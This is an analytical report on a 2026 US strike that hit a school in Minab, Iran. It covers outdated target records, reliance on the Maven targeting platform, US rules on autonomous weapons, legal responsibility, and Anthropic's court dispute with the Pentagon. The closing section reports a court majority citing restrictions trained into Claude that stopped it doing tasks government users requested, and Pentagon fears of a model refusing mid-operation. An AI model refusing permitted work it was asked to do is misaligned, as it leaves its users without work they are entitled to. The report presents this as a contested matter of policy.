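Before the war with Iran, analysts had to do similar work in a hurry. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports that they started with mobile missile sites and aircraft, which most directly threatened American forces. They gave fixed sites, including the one in Minab, lower priority, and the bombing began before they had updated everything.

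The analysts had a sensible order for checking targets, but commanders used a different one for the strikes. Central Command wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on its list. The Minab site became a recommended target for the first day, even though it was a low priority for checking.

If a fixed site's record had not been updated, commanders could have kept the site off the first day's target list. A building will still be there a week later, though its occupants may have left with their equipment. That is a real military disadvantage, but a small one if the rule delays only some of a thousand strikes.

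IBTimes UK also reports that both databases carried warnings that the intelligence on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency". If so, the databases gave adequate warning. The accusation against the commanders is the most serious claim about the strike, and it comes from unnamed sources. The New Arab attributes a similar account to CNN, so the two articles may share sources.

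Target vetting was another chance to catch the mistake. Under the non-public targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reviewed, vetting is an "optional process" that a commander may order once staff have assembled a target list. Officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is, and the 2019 remark was such a disagreement.

A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign, and the Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command did vet targets before the war. If it vetted this one, the reviewers missed the school, perhaps because the analyst's remark was in a tool they didn't search. In that case, making vetting compulsory would not have helped unless reviewers also had to search every tool. If Central Command didn't vet the site, compulsory vetting might have saved the school.

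Civilian-harm specialists would have started from different information. They map the civilians around a target, estimate how many may be present and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. The Pentagon expanded this work after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the staff across several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's September investigation.

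No specialist reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the specialists out of planning. If each review took an hour, one person working ten hours a day would need 100 days to review 1,000 targets, and a team of ten would need ten days. The larger team could have checked the first day's whole target list, but only if commanders had involved it early enough.

It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. But the specialists' methods were well suited to catching this mistake, because someone who maps local schools doesn't rely on the military's label for a building. They might also have recommended attacking the base at night. The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, the first day of the Iranian school week, when the building was full.

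A senior officer gave final approval as the last check, but he had to rely on his staff's earlier work. He could have caught this mistake only if the entry had shown how old the pictures were and that an analyst had questioned it.

### Bad data, Maven or haste

In March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation told the news outlet Semafor that human error, not AI, was the cause. According to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), they said analysts had missed subtle but important changes in satellite pictures. The building's history supports their account, because the site had changed nearly a decade before the war and the record was still wrong. No published account reports that a computer vision model mistook the school for a barracks.

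The officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry later told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven, the platform in which they prepared targets, and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Staff had entered the site into Maven with its old classification, and the site came out as a recommended target.

Some people seem to have treated the absence of a warning from Maven as evidence that the record was current. This is an unusual form of automation bias, which more often involves accepting something a machine suggests. Their inference would be reasonable only if Maven had checked for outdated records and testers had measured how many it missed.

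Palantir denies that Maven caused the mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company says that others are responsible for the data in Maven and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing points to a software failure. Its denial and the officials' account could both be true, since software can meet the terms of its contract while its users expect it to do more. Two people familiar with the contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings were not uncommon. Operational testers could have found this misunderstanding by adding an outdated record during an exercise and asking staff who was supposed to catch it.

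Since the strike, Palantir has added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or give a rate of false alarms. The function should help, provided people don't check less carefully because of it. The table uses invented rates and assumes that 10 records in a list of 1,000 are outdated and that the software and the reviewers miss records independently.

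| Method | Outdated records missed, on average |
|---|---|
| Reviewers alone, catching 90% | 1 |
| Software alone, catching 80% | 2 |
| Both, with reviewers as careful as before | 0.2 |
| Both, with reviewers now catching only 50% | 1 |

In the last row, the new software brings no improvement because the reviewers check its output less carefully. The military should therefore test the software and its users together.

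Automatically comparing targets with public maps would be a useful additional check because it uses information from outside the target database. If it flagged 5 percent of 1,000 targets and each flag took half an hour to investigate, a team of five could investigate all 50 in five hours. The Pentagon announced a similar AI project in June.

The third explanation is haste. Officials told Bloomberg that the demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. That helps explain why nobody corrected the record in February, but not why nobody had corrected it in the previous seven years. A Pentagon official involved in the inquiry blamed overconfidence in the intelligence, according to Фокус's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian report on the investigation.

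The bad record was the most basic cause, because a correct record would probably have kept the school off the list no matter how fast the staff worked. Haste and misplaced trust in Maven made the mistake harder to catch. Maven's share of the blame depends on whether anyone skipped a check because of it. The inquiry could find out by asking what each reviewer opened, how long the review took and what the reviewer believed Maven had already checked.

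### The UN mission's finding

The main public official findings come from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran. In a report dated 14 September, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

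The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It held that American forces acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. It called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use, as The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports.

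The evidence that nobody took basic precautions is strong, since the walls and playground had been visible for years. It is harder to judge from outside whether commanders knew of a substantial risk. The mission's conclusion is easier to defend if they overrode warnings that the records were out of date than if they sincerely believed that staff or software had checked the records. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so they presumably had little access to American records.

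The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, says the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That doesn't fit easily with the other accounts, such as Bloomberg's, whose sources describe an old entry for a military facility. Both could be true if planners had an old record of the building and a newer report about who was inside. But that would mean someone had been paying attention to the site shortly before the strike, which would make the failure to notice a school harder to excuse.

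The White House did not respond to the findings in detail. According to Zee News, its spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, said the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### The inquiry

Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March and promised to share the truth "when we have it". Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Central Command to lead the investigation. Six months later the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, though some reports have treated leaks about the preliminary findings as an official admission. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), for example, says the Pentagon accepted responsibility, but its source was a New York Times report based on people briefed on the inquiry.

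The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. According to Cohen, by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available intelligence on a strike. His sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews and let only a handful of officers see them. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and needed further study.

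Complicated failures are a good reason to delay a final report, but people who are still choosing targets should get urgent warnings before it is finished. In March, Central Command could have told its staff that Maven did not check for outdated records, without naming anyone or deciding who was at fault.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would stay private at least until after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Mark Esper, defence secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg that the United States should acknowledge its mistakes and fix them. On 22 November, 72news.ru, summarising reporting by The Atlantic in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), said the Pentagon had still not disclosed the causes of the strike.

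Members of Congress have tried to force the report's release. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion. But the Pentagon says the investigation is ongoing, and it could postpone the deadline by not declaring the report complete, which a fixed date would prevent.

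## Rules on human judgement, testing and responsibility

The main American rule on AI in weapons is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that binds every US service and command. It probably didn't apply to the software that helped prepare the Minab target list, because the directive covers weapons and not systems that only recommend what to attack. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress, and President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

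### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version in force when Trump gave that order, classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if someone is watching and could stop it. A *semi-autonomous* system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, though its software may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot.

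A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group, but a type of aircraft doesn't. The Air Force's drone wingmen are therefore semi-autonomous if the pilot picks each target. If the pilot sets only an area and a target description, they are autonomous and need senior approval.

The table applies the directive's definitions to some simple cases. The Pentagon has not published its own classification of any of them.

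| Example | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone fires at an aircraft the pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone fires at any aircraft of one type in a marked area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised drone shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed fighter | Autonomous, but exempt | No |
| Drone carries sensors and no weapons | Not covered | No |
| Software lists buildings for staff to approve | Apparently not covered | No |

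The exemption in the third row exists because nobody can approve each shot against a salvo of missiles. It covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed aircraft or drones against "materiel" (equipment) targets. The operator must be able to step in, so a drone seems to lose the exemption once an enemy jams its link. The directive leaves the definition of materiel to a separate dictionary and doesn't specify whether a crewed enemy jet counts.

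The omission in the last row is the most important. The directive excludes "systems that are not weapon systems", which leaves out a program that proposes targets on a screen, because it doesn't fire anything. But a wrong target list can send aircraft to hundreds of addresses and do far more harm than one faulty drone is likely to do. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system.

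CSIS is right about the danger, but its remedy could require a few very busy officials to review many planning tools. The Pentagon could instead extend the directive's testing duties to targeting software without requiring the senior review. Under that rule, testers would have had to check whether Maven's users understood what it did, including whether it flagged outdated records.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

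The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets.

Some of the detailed duties make the phrase more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request new instructions. Its controls must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and operators must know how to switch functions off. Anyone who authorises or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

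A flexible standard makes sense because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas staff may have a day to plan a strike on a headquarters. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't list the facts an operator must see, so an official can call almost any amount of human involvement appropriate. An officer who gives nominal approval to everything on the screen, as some Israeli officers described doing, might meet the standard.

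Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks of autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported a more favorable view among experts, who valued the directive's flow chart and new working group as guides through the approval process. According to both, the 2023 revision added few real limits.

The Air Force's own guidance is weaker still. Air Force Doctrine Note 25-1, published in April 2025, discusses how airmen might use AI in operations, but it is not binding, so an airman who ignores it has not broken an order. An investigator might still cite it as evidence of what a careful officer should have known.

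The services' joint doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says that humans currently initiate actions. It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It also warns that future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

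A Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide them.

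### Senior review and testing

An autonomous weapon that isn't exempt needs approval twice. Before formal development, the officials in charge of policy and of research must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US officer. Before fielding, the policy official and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the official in charge of acquisition. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

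The deputy defence secretary can waive this review in urgent cases, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. The waiver doesn't cover the separate section on testing, so a weapon rushed into a war without the review should still go through realistic tests.

Outsiders can't tell how often the Defense Department reviews lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through the review since it began in 2012. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes officials repeatedly refusing to discuss specific weapons. It may be that no weapon needed a review or that the reviews are secret. Congress now requires yearly reports on approved autonomous weapons, which should at least let some members find out whether reviews are happening.

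The testing rules, as written, are demanding. Testers must try the system in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must look for unplanned behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. If a change affects how the system moves between states, for example from "patrol" to "attack", they may have to retest the whole system.

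That last rule suits software with a short list of states that engineers wrote down. A learned agent may have no such list, and retraining can change when it attacks without adding or removing any named state. Testers would have to look for changes in behaviour by running the old and new versions through the same scenarios.

The directive also sets no error rate. Designers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which under the directive doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is reasonable for a weapon, but someone has to decide what is acceptable, ideally before seeing the test results.

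### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so some of the 2023 rules may have changed.

A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security in July, argues that the definitions should be updated but not replaced. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum calls for the directive to ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command.

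Critics worry more about what a hurried rewrite might remove. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Hegseth in a letter about the danger of shortening tests or limiting commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement. The Office of Senator Gallego says he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from killing American troops by mistake. He also asked whether the department had considered that an enemy might provoke an accident to turn allies against hosting US forces. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he objected to the "compressed" schedule.

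Ninety days is enough to fix definitions, but probably not to work out how much testing a learned agent needs after each retraining. Congress requires the Pentagon to notify its defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, which lets members object, but only after the change.

### More speed and fewer independent testers

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 puts pressure on these checks even where it leaves them in place. It directs the department to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive non-statutory requirements, which appear to include Directive 3000.09, although no such waiver is publicly known.

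Hegseth argues that moving too slowly is now a bigger risk than using AI that doesn't always do what its users intend. He has a point where an enemy already uses a capability that American crews lack. But the comparison depends on how likely the AI is to fail and how much harm a failure would do, and officials can't estimate either without tests. A 30-day target may suit a model that drafts letters, but it leaves little time to test one that summarises intelligence for a strike.

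The strategy came after cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 because the services had an interest in passing their own weapons. It approves test plans for major programmes and reports its findings to Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support.

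Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless. Critics argue that a programme's own managers have reasons to overlook faults that an outside office would report.

The services still have their own operational testers, including the Air Force team that gathered data at the Creech exercise under the rapid process for drone wingmen. Unlike DOT&E's reports, theirs go to commanders who want the aircraft. The directive also makes DOT&E responsible for setting standards for collecting data on autonomous weapons after fielding, and for deciding how much retesting some software changes need. Every update adds to that work, but the office now has half its former staff.

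Later plans could bring testers even closer to the people they judge. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September 2026 memo that sets out a path to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. A joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority to run operational tests. Users' involvement in testing is valuable because they often know best which conditions are realistic, but a commander who has promised results with a drone is a poor choice to decide whether it failed.

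### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would forbid the use of every new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". For example, lawyers would reject a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military target.

Australia, Sweden, China and Britain are parties to the protocol and must carry out these reviews. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined it. The US reviews its weapons anyway under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 repeats that duty for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and for modifications to them. The protocol doesn't require states to publish the results, so outsiders rarely learn how strict a review was.

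Lawyers can review a type of bomb once because each copy behaves in much the same way. For a machine-learning model, the legal conclusion depends on the error rate, which changes with the place, the weather and the software version. Lawyers rely on testers for that rate, so weaker testing also weakens legal review.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. Suppose engineers update a drone's software 50 times in a year, and each update changes its decision in a random 0.5 percent of test scenarios. No single update looks like a new weapon, but by the end of the year the drone's decision will have changed at least once in about 22 percent of the scenarios (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The directive requires a new senior review when a system's algorithms or targets "substantially differ" from the approved version, but it gives no threshold.

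A better procedure would compare each update with the version the lawyers last reviewed, not just with last week's. The lawyers would review the system again if its decisions had changed in more than, say, 2 percent of scenarios, or in any scenario involving a protected place such as a hospital. Most updates would then go through quickly.

States disagree about whether targeting software that only gives advice is a "means or method of warfare". A cautious state would review such software if officers rely on it to choose what to attack.

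The Pentagon is shortening some legal reviews. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need. The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Ten days is plenty of time to review a familiar radio jammer, but lawyers can review a gun that uses a learned model to tell drones from light aircraft that quickly only if the test data are already complete. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November, so its terms may have changed.

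### Britain's policy and the UN talks

Britain's 2022 policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It allows people to exercise control by setting limits in advance instead of supervising each attack, so in practice it could permit the same drone as the American standard, although its wording sounds stricter. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

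The larger difference is that the rules the British defence ministry issued in November 2024 apply to AI across the armed forces, not only to weapons, so they would cover a British tool that recommended targets. They also make named senior officers responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. Naming a responsible officer is useful only if that officer has the time and authority to stop a project.

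International talks have produced no binding rules on autonomous weapons. States discuss these weapons mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. An agreed draft would bind states only after they turned it into a treaty or protocol and joined it.

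Many states favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulating the rest. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any government can block a text. Supporters of a treaty have therefore also gone to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In November 2025, one of the Assembly's committees backed a resolution on the subject by 156 votes to five, with the United States and Russia among those against. The resolution is not binding, and a treaty without the countries building the most advanced systems would have limited effect on those systems.

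### Who answers for a wrongful attack

Existing law already applies to people who use AI, but the test differs at each level.

| Level | Main legal test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Intent or knowledge for most war crimes; neglect is enough for dereliction of duty under US military law | The operator honestly believed the software or the target record |
| Commander | Liable for unlawful orders, and for failing to stop or punish crimes by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about | A software error is not a subordinate's crime |
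| Programme office | Followed the rules on testing, review and warnings to users | A waiver may permit the shortcut, and US law bars most lawsuits over combat |
| Supplier | Met the contract and warned the government of known dangers | Contracts and test results are often secret |
| State | Its forces broke an international obligation | Often no court has jurisdiction |

The operator is usually the easiest to defend. A pilot who bombs a school that the target record lists as a barracks does not intend to kill children. Prosecutors would have to show that the pilot knew the building was a school, or at least ignored an obvious warning. Some international courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient fault for attacks on civilians, and the UN mission found recklessness in the Minab strike.

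A commander may have personally ignored the duty to verify targets even if no subordinate committed a crime. A prosecutor could ask whether the commander ordered the strike knowing that records were out of date. To answer that, the prosecutor needs records of what the commander saw on the screen, which are usually classified.

Staff in a programme office do not choose targets, but one of them may have decided to skip the test that would have revealed a fault. That person can be disciplined if the decision broke a rule. A foreign family has almost no chance of winning compensation in an American court, because the law that allows people to sue the government excludes claims arising from combat and from injuries abroad.

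A supplier can use a defence that the US Supreme Court set out in 1988. It requires that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the product met them, and that the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about and the government didn't. Machine learning complicates the first condition, because no specification describes everything a trained model will do. A supplier using the defence may have to show how precisely the government defined the acceptable error rate.

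Better records would help at every level. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a useful rule for AI-written code, in force since September 2026. Developers stay fully accountable for this code, people must review changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and versions they used. A similar record for each strike could store the software version, the recommendation, the evidence the officer opened and the time spent on it. Investigators could then tell a careless officer from one the system misled.

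States are easier to hold responsible in theory. Under a 1907 treaty that binds the United States, a country is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where appropriate. Nobody has to prove which officer was at fault. But the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another country would normally need a specific treaty to bring a case there.

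### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons create a deeper problem than a lack of evidence or courts. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. Both assume that people can fairly be blamed only for what they could foresee and control. If a learning weapon kills someone in a way its makers and users couldn't predict, neither group can fairly be blamed. Punishing the machine would be pointless, so nobody can be held responsible for the death. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

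One reply is that people can foresee a rate of errors without foreseeing each one. If a commander knows that a weapon misidentifies 1 target in 200 and uses it against 1,000 targets, the commander can expect about five mistakes. The commander can't know which five, but is still responsible for deciding that the attack was worth that risk and for taking precautions.

An officer is harder to hold responsible for relying on a system when its stated error rate is wrong. An officer who trusted the inflated confidence score of the Air Force's experimental target-recognition program, for example, would have had a reasonable excuse. Responsibility would then fall on whoever released the program without testing it under the conditions of use. If no reasonable test could have revealed the fault, a resulting death might be an accident for which nobody deserves punishment, as sometimes happens with ordinary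 weapons, but the state could still owe compensation.

Governments can also assign responsibility in advance, for example by making an officer answer for every weapon that a drone releases. But this may make the officer a scapegoat. A pilot supervising four drones during a fight may be formally responsible for shots that nobody could have checked in time. Assigning responsibility is fair only if the person has enough time and information to judge each shot, and the power to refuse it.

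The cases documented so far don't fit the philosophical argument about a responsibility gap well. In Gaza, according to the officers, people chose the score threshold and how long to spend on each check. In Minab, people left an old record uncorrected for years. Responsibility is hard to assign in these cases because many people each contributed a little and the public can't see who knew what. A responsibility gap of the kind philosophers describe is more likely with learned agents that choose targets themselves, especially if engineers retrain them faster than testers can measure their errors.

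### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court over whether a supplier may set its own limits on military use of its products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* traces the dispute to a $200 million contract of July 2025 and later talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. In January, Hegseth's strategy required vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to allow use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

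Anthropic says today's AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the military makes operational decisions and says these two exceptions concern broad areas of use. The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and the law should set the limits, and that a private company should have no say in the chain of command. It also fears that a model might refuse a task during an operation.

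On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority cited restrictions trained into Claude, which had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

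Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that in August a California judge had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could apply to every contractor, as CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case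 Next?* that the court would grant it. He based his forecast on only three earlier cases.

These rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, not whether autonomous weapons are lawful or reliable. The Pentagon has a strong practical case against depending on software that may stop working for reasons its crews can't predict. That is a stronger argument for stating every restriction clearly and testing how the model behaves near it, or for choosing another supplier, than for labelling the company a security risk.

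Company limits are also an unreliable safeguard for the public. A company can change them under commercial pressure, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that has none. The June memorandum gives the government more power over vendors. According to Small Wars Journal's summary, it requires contracts to prohibit vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval.

Allowing "any lawful use" of AI lets the Pentagon set many of its own limits. No American statute bans autonomous weapons in general, so much of the restraint comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. Congress could put the directive's main requirements into law, including realistic testing and a human decision on each target where time allows. Neither a supplier nor a defence secretary could then remove those requirements alone.
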